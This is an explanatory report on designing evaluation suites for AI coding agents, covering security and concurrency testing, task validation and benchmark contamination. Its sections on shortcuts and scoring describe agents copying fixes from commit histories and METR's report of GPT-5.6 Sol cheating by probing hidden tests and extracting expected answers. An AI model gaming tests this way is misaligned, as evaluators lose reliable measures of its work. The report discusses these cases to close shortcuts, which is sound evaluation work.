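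A security test that carries out an attack is more convincing, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. Its main weakness is that it covers few attacks. When Yu and colleagues varied the attacks on 40 tasks, the new versions succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the originals. A test for one flaw also won't find a different one, and a single run can miss flaws that depend on timing, such as data races. A test can also raise false alarms if it requires one particular defence. Wu and colleagues found a SusVibes test that checks whether the program calls a specific helper function, although the SusVibes researchers had revised tests by hand to avoid this problem.

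Chen, Huang and colleagues added a static analysis tool, Semgrep, to look for new flaws, and labelled the patches it flagged "suspicious" rather than "vulnerable". The cautious label was wise, because when they examined 120 flagged programs by hand, they judged only 11.4% to be vulnerable, 39.0% to be risky under certain conditions, and the rest to be harmless.

Experts can judge what tests and tools don't cover, such as whether a permission makes sense for the business. But they are slow, can miss flaws, and may object to a gap that other code already closes. In CASE-Bench, manual attempts to exploit the programs agreed with the automated verdicts 95.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the tests are accurate, but weaker evidence about reviewers who only read the code. Halden can measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing ten old versions with known flaws and ten fixed versions into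 the patches they review. If they approve two of the flawed versions and reject one of the fixed ones, their miss rate is 20% and their false alarm rate is 10%.

For the score itself, Halden should use security tests, and send static alarms to an expert.

### What the benchmarks have found

The table gives one strong result from each benchmark. LSCBench is short for Last Secure Code Benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model and scaffold | Functional rate | Joint rate | Unsafe share |
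|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 | o1, no tools | 60% | about 29% | about 50% |
| SusVibes | 186 | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% (including suspicious patches) |
| CASE-Bench | 145 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.0% | 18.4% | 75% |
| LSCBench | 450 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

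The tasks differ too much for the rows to show a trend. LSCBench tested the newest models, and its best joint rate was 25.1%, for Claude Fable 5. So even agents that complete around 90% of the tasks usually leave the flaw in. Nearly all of the tasks outside BaxBench come from places where a developer had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. These figures therefore don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is unsafe.

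Results in LSCBench also varied by type of flaw. The six agents had a joint rate of 34.3% on memory errors, which a careful programmer prevents with a local check. On tasks that risked exposing private information, they succeeded once in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents don't think about how people will use and attack the finished program. That may be true, but the agents may also have been unable to tell which information was private. The reviewers checked that the requests didn't give away the fix, but their checklist didn't cover whether a developer could have inferred the security rule.

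### Reminding the agent about security

Wu and colleagues also ran four of the agents after adding one sentence to each request that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max gained 17 and 16 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. No functional rate changed by more than 3.2 points.

Reminders helped less in some other experiments. In CASE-Bench, where the models had no tools, a general reminder raised the joint rate by 1.3 points and lowered the functional rate by 1.8, partly because some programs began to reject harmless input. The main SusVibes runs already included a general reminder, and naming the exact type of weakness raised Claude 4 Sonnet's joint rate only from 11.8% to 15.1%, about six more tasks. When the agent first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, the joint rate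 rose to 14.5%, but the functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In BaxBench, a general reminder helped the reasoning models considerably and the others very little. Newer models may be better at acting on a reminder, but the tasks and scaffolds also differ.

A general reminder can't tell an agent about a rule it hasn't found. Halden can use this to learn why its agent fails, by running the same 20 pairs with different requests. Joint rates might look like this:

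| Request | Controls using Django's permissions | Tasks using Halden's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 50% | 20% |
| General reminder | 80% | 25% |
| Reminder that names the permission function | 80% | 65% |

Here the general reminder widens the gap from 30 points to 55, because it helps only where the agent already knows what to do. Naming the function narrows the gap to 15 points. Halden could then describe its permission system in the instructions the agent reads before every task, and rerun the test without the reminders.

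## Building tests for concurrent code

About 20 of Halden's 400 past changes involved concurrent code. A booking server, for example, can serve many customers at once by giving each one a thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the others. The threads share the program's memory. The order in which the computer runs their steps, called the schedule, can change every time the program runs.

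### Two threads and one counter

Suppose Halden counts the containers on a ship with this Java code:

```
static int booked = 0;

static void book() {
    int seen = booked;
    booked = seen + 1;
}
```

Two customers book at once, so two threads each call `book()`. The count should go from 0 to 2, but this schedule loses a booking:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | `booked` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 | | 0 |
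| 2 | | Reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Writes 1 | | 1 |
| 4 | | Writes 1 | 1 |

These four steps can run in six orders, four of which lose a booking. In practice the two safe orders are far more common because each call is so short that the threads rarely overlap.

The counter has a data race, meaning two threads access the same memory with nothing controlling the order, and at least one of them writes to it. The usual repair is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread holds the lock from its read to its write, no booking can be lost.

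Locks can also cause deadlocks. Suppose that moving a container between two ships requires both ships' locks. If thread A holds the first ship's lock and needs the second, while thread B holds the second and needs the first, both wait forever.

A program without data races can still lose bookings. If `book()` took the lock to read, released it, and took it again to write, it would have no data race, but the schedule in the table could still happen.

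### How many runs are enough

A hidden test could call `book()` from two threads and check that the count is 2. This is a weak oracle because each run tests only one schedule. If the fault appears in 1% of runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, or about 37%

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, Halden needs

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, rounded up to 299 runs

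A test that triggers a fault in 0.1% of runs would need 2,995 independent runs for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Such a test would rarely get into a benchmark like Harvest, whose tests had to fail on the unfixed code.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, each with a 1% chance of exposing the fault. Repeated runs on one machine may break that assumption, because they tend to produce similar schedules. A fault that appears only on a busy machine could go undetected in 10,000 runs on an idle one. Halden should spread its runs over machines with different loads and numbers of processors, and treat 299 runs as a minimum.

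*Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Kafka, a widely used system for passing data between programs, that went unnoticed for about four years. Kafka's developers had already written tests that could trigger the fault, but the thread schedule needed to trigger it had never occurred.

### Race detectors, controlled schedules and formal models

A race detector records how threads use memory while a program runs, and reports conflicting accesses that no synchronization puts in order. It can find the race in `book()` even when the count is correct, so it usually needs far fewer runs than a test that checks only the result. But it finds only data races, and only in code that the test runs.

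*DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month test of a tool Uber built to repair races in its own Go code. Each patch had to pass 1,000 runs of the tests for every package it changed, with a race detector finding no sign of the race. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo and produced such patches for 224 of 404 races, of which developers accepted 193. They rejected the other 31 for reasons including poor readability, and some of those patches were wrong despite passing the tests.

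Controlled exploration goes further by choosing which thread runs next. Fray does this for Java programs. With ten minutes per program, it found 46 of 53 known faults. Java PathFinder (JPF), an older tool that simulates the machine on which Java programs run, found 27, and rr, which controls threads through the operating system, found 26. Six of Fray's seven misses were data races. Fray switches threads only where they coordinate, such as at a lock, so it would not switch between the read and the write in `book()`. Halden should therefore also use a race detector.

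Li, Kang and colleagues also ran Fray on 2,664 existing tests from three large Java projects and found 18 faults that could make 371 of the tests fail. Many of the failing schedules were improbable, such as one in which a thread finishes a ten-second sleep before another thread has done anything, and some developers were unwilling to fix the faults behind them. Halden should ask a developer whether a failing schedule is plausible before marking an agent's patch wrong because of it.

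Model checking tries every schedule within set limits, which makes it the most thorough method for small programs. Java PathFinder (JPF) can do this, but it couldn't run any of 2,664 real tests because it lacks support for many Java features.

A formal model describes a system's possible states and steps in a mathematical language such as TLA⁺, and a program then searches the model for deadlocks and other faults. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can write such models from the code of real systems, the simplest of which is a type of lock. Halden could use a model to check the design of its job scheduler, but it would still have to test the agent's code, which might not match the model.

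### Random schedules with a guarantee

Choosing a thread uniformly at random for each step can be a poor way to explore schedules. If a fault appears only when one particular thread of two takes 20 steps before the other takes any, this method produces that schedule with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes probabilistic concurrency testing, which uses fewer random choices. The method depends on a fault's depth, the smallest number of ordering conditions that are enough to trigger it. If one thread uses an object before another has created it, the depth is usually 1. The lost booking has depth 2, because A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes. The deadlock between two ships also has depth 2.

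For *n* threads, *k* steps and a fault of depth *d*, the method works like this:

1. Give the threads random priorities, all of them at least *d*.
2. Choose *d* − 1 random steps at which a priority will change.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. When a thread reaches the first chosen step, lower its priority to 1. At the second, lower it to 2, and so on.

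Each run finds the fault with a probability of at least

1 / (*n* × *k*ᵈ⁻¹)

With 4 threads, 1,000 steps and a depth of 2, this is 1 / (4 × 1,000) = 1/4,000. A 95% chance of finding the fault would take about 12,000 runs, or 20 minutes if each run takes a tenth of a second. At depth 3, the probability falls to one in four million, and the same chance of finding the fault would take two weeks. The scheduler makes new random choices for each run, so it is much safer to assume that runs are independent here than with ordinary repeated runs.

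This bound is a worst case. For the counter, with 2 threads and 4 steps, the bound is 1/8, but the actual probability of losing a booking is 1/4. The thread with the higher priority goes first, and a booking disappears if the priority change falls between that thread's read and its write. The bound is lower because some faults occur only if a particular thread goes first, whereas this one can occur whichever thread does. Burckhardt and colleagues also reduced *k* by counting only steps at which threads coordinate. If 50 of the 1,000 steps involved coordination, the bound would rise to 1/200 and about 600 runs would be enough.

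Despite its guarantee, the method made fewer tests fail than two newer methods in Fray's experiments on real projects. It made 323 tests fail, compared with 363 and 368 for the newer methods and 291 for choosing threads at random. No scheduler can reveal a fault if the test's input never reaches the faulty code.

### Benchmarks of concurrent code

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud et al., 2026) tested how well 23 models write short concurrent Java programs without tools. The 115 problems consist of 43 from a textbook and 72 variants of them. Java PathFinder (JPF) explored the thread schedules of each solution within set limits. GPT-5 passed 77.4% of the problems on its first attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 67.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 66.1%. All three models are now old.

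The oracle made mistakes in both directions. Reviewers read 115 of the programs that had passed and confirmed only 106. Four of the other nine passed the wrong variables at runtime, which JPF can't detect because it doesn't check programs against their intended behaviour. Of Claude's 37 failures, 15 were errors from JPF or its environment, compared with four of GPT-5's, so the true difference between the models could be much smaller. Halden should check a program's output as well as its schedules, and rerun any task on which the checker itself hits an error.

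Tests of repair often draw on older collections of faults, many of them built to compare detection tools. *DataRaceBench* contains small programs with and without data races, so it measures false alarms as well as misses. GoBench collects faults from real Go projects. Such collections are useful for trying out an oracle, but they are poor tests of whether an agent can handle unfamiliar faults. Go's developers have added a set of GoBench's programs to the language's public source code, where models have probably seen them. Some older faults are also too easy to trigger. The evaluation in *Experimental Setup* left out 11 programs from SCTBench, another collection, because their faults could appear in every run.

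The choice of programs and faults can also make a repair test easier. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) uses 43 Java faults from older collections, but excludes programs too long for the model and faults that Java PathFinder (JPF) can't detect.

DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench*, which was still unfinished in July 2026, will contain nearly 200 real concurrency bugs in Go, Rust, C and C++. It scores agents separately on finding, reproducing and fixing bugs. Each bug has its own oracle because concurrency bugs don't always cause a crash or any other standard signal. DAPLab has not published any scores yet.

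Agents may need help reproducing concurrency bugs. In *ConCovUp* (2026), the tests that Claude Code wrote for nine libraries averaged 36.6% on a measure of shared-memory coverage. A system that first analysed the code to find where threads share memory reached 68.1%.

Finding a fault can also depend on what the agent can see. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites evidence that leading models reliably find races and deadlocks in small programs shown in full. The paper's own agent had to search about 406,000 lines, and only the running system's state recorded which schedule had happened. Halden's repair tasks should include the logs and race reports that its developers would have.

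### Making the concurrency unfamiliar

*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to what Halden needs. Agents wrote seven numerical programs in C++ with each of four frameworks for splitting work between processors. OpenMP has plenty of public example code, HPX and StarPU have less, and TTG has very little. As a control, agents also wrote a sequential version of each program, which does one thing at a time.

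The three strongest of five open-weight models wrote correct sequential programs in 20 of 21 cases (95%). They wrote correct programs that actually ran in parallel in 17 of 21 cases with OpenMP (81%), 17 with HPX, 16 with StarPU and 11 with TTG (52%). The success rate fell 14 points from sequential code to OpenMP and another 29 from OpenMP to TTG.

Across the four frameworks Bantel and colleagues tested, the same models succeeded in all 12 attempts at a simple vector operation but in only 4 of 12 at Cholesky factorisation, a way of breaking up a matrix. That difference is bigger than the one between OpenMP and TTG, so the results don't really support the paper's conclusion that success depends more on how familiar the framework is than on how hard the algorithm is. TTG is also the youngest framework and works quite differently from OpenMP, so rarity may not explain the whole gap between them.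 An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?* (2026), found a similar gap in Julia, where two commercial models did comparably well with the common tools for parallel work but showed recurring weaknesses with a less common one, Dagger.jl.

Halden can build its own version by preparing the same task in three forms: one sequential, one using Java's standard threads, and one using Halden's in-house job scheduler. If the agent fails the sequential form, concurrency isn't the main problem.

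A project's own locking rules are another source of novelty. Suppose Halden's code must lock the lower-numbered ship first, which prevents the deadlock described earlier. The task is to write a function that moves containers between ships, and the hidden test runs two moves in opposite directions under controlled schedules. The rule has to appear somewhere the agent can read it. Examples from the project may help too. When Behrang and colleagues gave models similar past fixes from Uber's code, the share of races they could fix rose from 47% to 66%.

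Halden can also move a known fault to another runtime, the software that runs a program's threads. In one case at Uber, a program started many threads and waited until its count of unfinished ones reached zero. Each thread added itself to the count only after it had started, so the count could be zero while threads were still unfinished, and the program could continue too early. The correct fix is to add each thread to the count before starting it. A lock on the shared data would make it safe to read, but some results could still be missing.

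Halden could recreate this fault in its job scheduler and keep the Go version as the control. The same ordering condition should trigger the fault in both versions. Not every fault can be recreated outside Go, though. *Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied 171 faults and attributed more than half to problems specific to Go.

### Catching solutions that remove the parallelism

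The easiest way to avoid concurrency faults is to write sequential code. Bantel and colleagues asked one model, Qwen3.6-35B, for 28 parallel programs. Of these, 23 gave correct results, but seven of the 23 contained no parallelism. One of the seven handed the whole sequential algorithm to StarPU as a single task. Excluding those seven lowers the model's score from 82% to 57%.

Huang and colleagues caught some solutions of this kind by counting threads. But a program can start eight threads and make them take turns, so Halden should measure speed. Suppose pricing 10,000 quotes takes 40 seconds sequentially and 8 seconds with the reference patch on eight processors. If an agent's patch holds a single lock during every price calculation, it will still take about 40 seconds. A 12-second limit on the median of five runs on an otherwise idle machine would catch it.

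The limit should come from the reference patch, because the possible speedup depends on the computation. On 64 processor cores, most of the correct programs for approximating π ran 48 to 61 times as fast as on one. The median speedup for the vector operation was only 1.4 times, because memory speed limited it. Halden should also compare total times rather than speedups. Qwen3.6-35B's π programs had almost ideal speedups from extra cores, yet they took ten times as long per step as other models' programs.

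The tests should use full-sized inputs and several numbers of threads. One program for computing π was given 2³² steps and stored that number in a variable too small to hold it, which turned it into zero. The program then did only the first thread's share of the work, so its answer was correct only when it ran with one thread.

Before running an agent, Halden can try its checks on five versions of the booking server, in which each thread calculates a price slowly and then updates the counter or counters:

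| Version | One ordinary run | Race detector | Controlled schedules | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Usually passes | Fails | May pass | Passes |
| Separate locking for the read and the write | Usually passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Two ships' locks, taken in opposite orders | Usually passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| One lock, held during the price calculation too | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
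| One lock, held only from read to write | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only the last version is both correct and fast. Each of the other four can pass all but one of these checks, so Halden should require an agent's patch to pass every check.

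## Checking the tasks, closing shortcuts and renewing the suite

Halden now has draft tasks on all six axes. Some will be impossible, and an agent will be able to pass others without doing the work. Halden has to find these tasks before it runs an agent, and then keep the rest of the suite from becoming familiar to later models.

### Five checks for every task

Suppose one request is "Give customers 5% off when they book more than ten containers." Freight costs €100 a container, and every booking carries a €200 fuel surcharge. A hidden test books 12 containers and expects a price of €1,340. Halden should check five things before using the task:

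| Check | A fault it could find here |
|---|---|
| The reference patch passes | The expected price dates from before a rate change |
| An empty change fails | The only test books nine containers, which get no discount anyway |
| A second correct solution passes | The test calls a function named `bulk_discount`, which only the reference patch contains |
| Plausible wrong solutions fail | No test books exactly ten containers, so a patch that gives them the discount passes |
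| An independent person can solve the task with what the agent gets | The request doesn't say whether the discount covers the fuel surcharge |

The 12 containers cost €1,340 if the discount covers only the freight, and €1,330 if it covers the surcharge too. If Halden's other discounts all leave the surcharge alone, a careful developer would probably apply this one only to the freight, and the request can stay as it is. If the code contains no such examples, Halden should add the rule to the request.

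A developer who solves the task without seeing the reference patch provides both the second solution and the independent attempt. If that solution fails the hidden tests, Halden has to work out whether the mistake is in the solution or the tests. Halden can create plausible wrong solutions by making small changes to the reference patch, such as replacing "more than ten" with "at least ten", or it can reuse failed patches from earlier agents.

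Halden should also repeat the automated checks to find tests that pass or fail at random. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, did this for SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent GitHub issues, and kept only tasks that gave the same results every time.

Large benchmarks tend to rely on automated checks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turned GitHub issues into 21,336 Python tasks. For each task, the pipeline confirmed that at least one new test failed on the original code, that the failing tests passed after the reference patch, and that the other new tests kept passing. The Pylint task whose tests import a function that the issue never mentions would meet all three conditions.

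To replace human review, researchers trained a language model to predict how people had rated SWE-bench tasks. Its ratings of whether the tests were fair matched people's on 67% of 413 examples. Its ratings of whether the issue was clear matched 79% of the time, slightly less than the 80% it would have scored by always giving the more common rating. Halden has few enough tasks for people to read them all.

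*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* admits a coding task only if the reference patch gets full marks and the unchanged code scores at most 0.3 out of 1. The benchmark gives partial credit, so an agent that does nothing can still score up to 0.3 on some tasks. Halden grades its tasks as pass or fail, so an empty change should always fail.

### What OpenAI's audits found

Human reviewers can miss many faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, even though three experts had independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task is based on a fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, that resolved three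 separate issues with the same function. The task describes only one of these issues, but its tests cover all three.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that its o3 model often failed, and impossible tasks are most likely to be found there. An audit of these tasks could also easily miss tests that are too lenient, because wrong patches pass them and the task looks solved.

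In February, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter used the requests, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. Language-model agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

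OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which closely match Halden's last three checks. A second correct solution can reveal tests that are too strict, plausible wrong solutions can reveal tests that are too lenient, and an independent developer can find incomplete or misleading requests.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, or about 587. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents reviewing the tasks found overly lenient tests in only about 30, so on at least 26 other broken tasks the model met requirements that the request had left out or misstated. It may have guessed them, remembered the fix or found it somewhere.

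Some benchmarks leave details out on purpose. One request in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* asks for the revenue from an experiment, excluding purchases "that happen long afterward", without saying how long. The agent has to look for the answer in the project. Developers often write requests like this, so they're reasonable to test, but only if the project contains the answer. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each repository so that they could tell whether nearby code settled an ambiguity.

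### Closing the shortcuts

An agent can also pass a sound task without solving it. These are the most common ways, with a safeguard for each:

| Shortcut | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Reading the fix in later commits | Remove all history after the base commit, including other branches and tags |
| Finding the fix online | Block the internet, and supply the manuals and packages that the task needs |
| Installing a later release that contains the fix | Offer only package versions released before the base commit |
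| Reading the hidden tests or the reference patch | Add the grading files after the agent has finished |
| Changing the tests or the program that runs them | Copy the agent's patch into a fresh container and grade it there |
| Writing code that recognises the test inputs | Use values and file names in the hidden tests that the agent hasn't seen |

Epoch AI uses the first two safeguards when it runs SWE-bench Verified. It keeps the history from before the issue, which gives the agent more of the information a developer would have than a single initial commit would. To make old projects install properly, Zhang and colleagues built a package server that offers only versions from before the base commit. Leaving this server on while the agent works would also prevent it from downloading later releases.

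The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how access to existing fixes affects scores. Hyrax (2026), a second-hand account, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-Bench Pro and had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes. When Cursor blocked access to the repositories' later history and restricted internet access, the pass rate fell to 73.0%.

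If both figures describe the same runs, the model had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have given a score of 32%, less than half the model's score with the shortcuts closed. Halden should therefore close a shortcut and run the task again rather than correct the score afterwards. Before the real runs, it can look for remaining shortcuts by asking an agent to pass a few tasks by any means available.

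### Scoring an agent that cheats

Some agents will find shortcuts that nobody thought of, so Halden also needs a rule for scoring runs that use them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

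METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The table shows how much the estimate depended on how cheating was counted. The last column applies the same three rules to an invented set of 20 tasks, of which an agent passes 10 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 6.

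| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate | 95% confidence interval | Pass rate on 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 10 / 16 = 62.5% |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 14 / 20 = 70% |

METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated left it with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. A pass rate is less sensitive to how those runs are scored, because it can't change by more than their share of all runs.

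For its main score, Halden should count cheating as failure, as METR normally does, because the agent didn't do what the developers asked. It should also report how often each agent cheated, and rerun those tasks after closing the shortcut. Halden has to state in the request what is off limits, because METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and because reading a project's history is part of doing a developer's job properly.

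Cheating on the controls can widen the gap, as memorised fixes can. If an agent found the fixes for 3 of 20 public Python controls online, and could not have solved those tasks otherwise, counting them as passes would add 15 percentage points to the control pass rate and therefore to the gap.

### How a suite loses its novelty

Once a suite is public, its tasks and answers can end up in a model's training data. A private suite can leak too, for example when its tasks are sent to a hosted model. Scores then rise because the model has seen the answers.

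Training on similar tasks can make a suite familiar to an agent even if none of the suite's own tasks leak. Badertdinov and colleagues built their 21,336 tasks largely for training agents, and used the same pipeline to produce a separate test. An agent trained on thousands of such tasks may really be better at fixing Python issues, but those issues are no longer an unfamiliar kind of task for it. If AI developers began training models on invented languages with odd rules, Dray would become much less novel even if nobody outside Halden had ever seen it.

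Better tools can also make a suite too easy, as they did for GPT-5.4 in the esoteric languages. That kind of rise in scores is a real improvement, because the languages are as rare as before.

### Four ways to renew it

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Models are unlikely to have seen the answers | Outsiders can't look for faults |
| Dated refreshes | New tasks come from after a model's release | The code around them may be old and familiar |
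| Generated variants | The supply is almost unlimited | Developers can train models on similar variants |
| Open release with versions | Anyone can rerun and inspect the tasks | Models can train on each version once it is out |

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held back and 276 private, according to Verdent, a software vendor. Morph, another vendor, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both the public and private rankings in September 2026, scoring 61.5% and 51.5% respectively. The model may have scored lower on the private tasks because it had seen some of the public ones, or because the private ones are harder. The private tasks may also contain as many faults as the public ones, but outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's audit on them.

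SWE-rebench renews its suite with dated tasks, and by June 2026 it had 860 Python tasks grouped by month (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). Its public rankings mark any result that includes issues from before the model's release. Badertdinov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 31.1% on tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% on tasks from March and April. The other 12 results rose by an average of 0.9 points, so the later tasks were probably no harder. GPT-4.1 may have seen some of the January issues, but one drop among 13 results is weak evidence of this.

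A low score on fresh tasks doesn't prove that a model memorised the old ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the same settings, and it resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. They suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench, but the fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also bigger, changing an average of 3.3 files compared with 1.25.

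The other SWE-bench-Live comparisons only weakly support the overfitting explanation. The agent resolved 22.96% of tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller. But only 216 tasks came from the SWE-bench projects, so the four-point difference could easily be chance. The agent's results also showed no clear trend across tasks dated from early 2024 to early 2025, even though a model released in February 2025 had more opportunity to learn the older fixes.

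The supply of new work limits how often a benchmark can refresh. *LiveBench* (2024), a broader test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions in each update, so the full set is replaced in roughly six months. SWE-rebench has moved from small monthly updates to larger batches, with 110 new tasks for March to May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. Harvest also needs replacements because old changes become harder to reverse.

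Halden makes about 96 Tarn changes a year. If half of them pass the five checks, it gets 12 new tasks each quarter, enough to replace half of its 20 Tarn tasks. It makes only about 20 concurrent changes a year, so the same replacement would take a year. Generated variants can fill the gap. Halden could give its scheduler tasks new names and a different locking rule, or change Dray's unusual `repeat` rule. Each variant has to pass the five checks again, because changing a rule can make an old test wrong.

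*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* has 80 coding tasks, of which 46 use newly written code and 34 come from real commits to projects such as Django. Its developers rewrote each request so that a web search wouldn't lead to the original issue. They publish everything, including the hidden tests and reference patches, and plan to replace tasks in later versions as models become exposed to them.

Rewriting the request probably does little to stop a model from remembering those 34 fixes. In the disguised repositories described earlier, rewording the issue lowered scores much less than renaming the code did. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that models may have seen the original code.

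Anyone who publishes tasks can also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find and remove the files from their training data. OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files as well. Neither measure works if developers ignore the string or someone reposts the tasks without protection.

### Detecting the loss

The most direct way to find out whether exposure has raised the scores is to keep an unpublished set of equal difficulty. Suppose Halden writes 400 Dray tasks and wants to share some with other companies. It sorts them by level, splits each level in half at random, and publishes one half. Before publication, it runs a current model on both halves. It then does the same with each new model:

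| | Published tasks | Unpublished tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before publication | 48% | 46% | 2 points |
| New model, a year later | 74% | 60% | 14 points |

The new model scores 14 points higher on the unpublished tasks, so a large part of its improvement is real. The gap between the published and unpublished scores has grown by 12 points, which is a rough estimate of how much exposure has inflated the published score. With 200 tasks in each half, the margin of error on the 14-point gain is about 9 points, but with 50 in each it would be about 18, and Halden couldn't rule out chance.

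This comparison can't detect targeted training, which would raise scores on both halves. Halden could write a small set of tasks for a version of Dray with a different unusual rule. If people find these tasks no harder, but the new model does much worse on them than on either half, the model has probably learned the old rule without getting better at learning new ones.

Halden should also protect the unpublished tasks by running them only once or a few times for each new model, under a contract that stops the provider from keeping them. Nobody should use the results to adjust the scaffold, because that would gradually tune it to those particular tasks.

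### Retiring tasks

Halden should write its rules for retiring tasks before it sees any results. These would cover most cases:

- If a task turns out to be faulty, remove it and recalculate every agent's earlier score without it.
- If an answer has leaked, move the task to a practice set. A hidden test on a public website is enough evidence, as is a model that knows an obscure detail of the fix without seeing the code.
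- If every agent passes a task in two successive rounds, stop using it to compare agents, but keep it for estimating how much of Halden's work an agent can do.
- If Halden can no longer rebuild the environment, or no longer does that kind of work, remove the task.
- When a novel task goes, remove its matched control too.

Keeping the easy tasks in the estimate matters because removing them lowers an agent's score even though the agent is no worse. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, including 30 that every agent passes. Without those 30, its score falls from 70% to 40/70, or 57%.

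A developer should review any task that every agent fails, but the failures alone are no reason to remove it. Halden should also review a random sample of passes. Reviewing only failures would remove the faults that lower scores and keep the ones that raise them.

Each version of the suite needs its own number, and Halden should run at least one old agent on both versions whenever it replaces tasks. If that agent scores 55% on the first version and 49% on the second, the new tasks are probably harder. A new agent that scores 60% on the second version should be compared with the old agent's 49%, not its 55%, which makes it 11 points better instead of 5.

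## Running the suite and calculating the results

Halden can now run its pilot, which has 20 pairs of tasks on each of the six axes. Before the first run, it should write down every setting that could change the result.

### Settings to fix and record

| Setting | Halden's choice |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and reasoning setting |
| Scaffold | One version number, with the same instruction files for every task |
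| Tools | File editing, a shell, code search and Halden's build command |
| Documentation | The manual for the task's language or build tool |
| Network access | None, apart from the connection to the model |
| Time | 90 minutes, or 20 builds for tasks about build tools |
| Tokens | 10 million per run, with the context limit recorded too |
| Attempts | One, with no feedback from the hidden tests |

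It is hard to predict a score from the model's name alone. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared public SWE-bench Verified results and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 168 of the 500 tasks in one scaffold and 317 in another. Different teams had built and tuned those scaffolds, so the runs may have differed in other ways too. Only 46% of the entries listed their model in a usable form.

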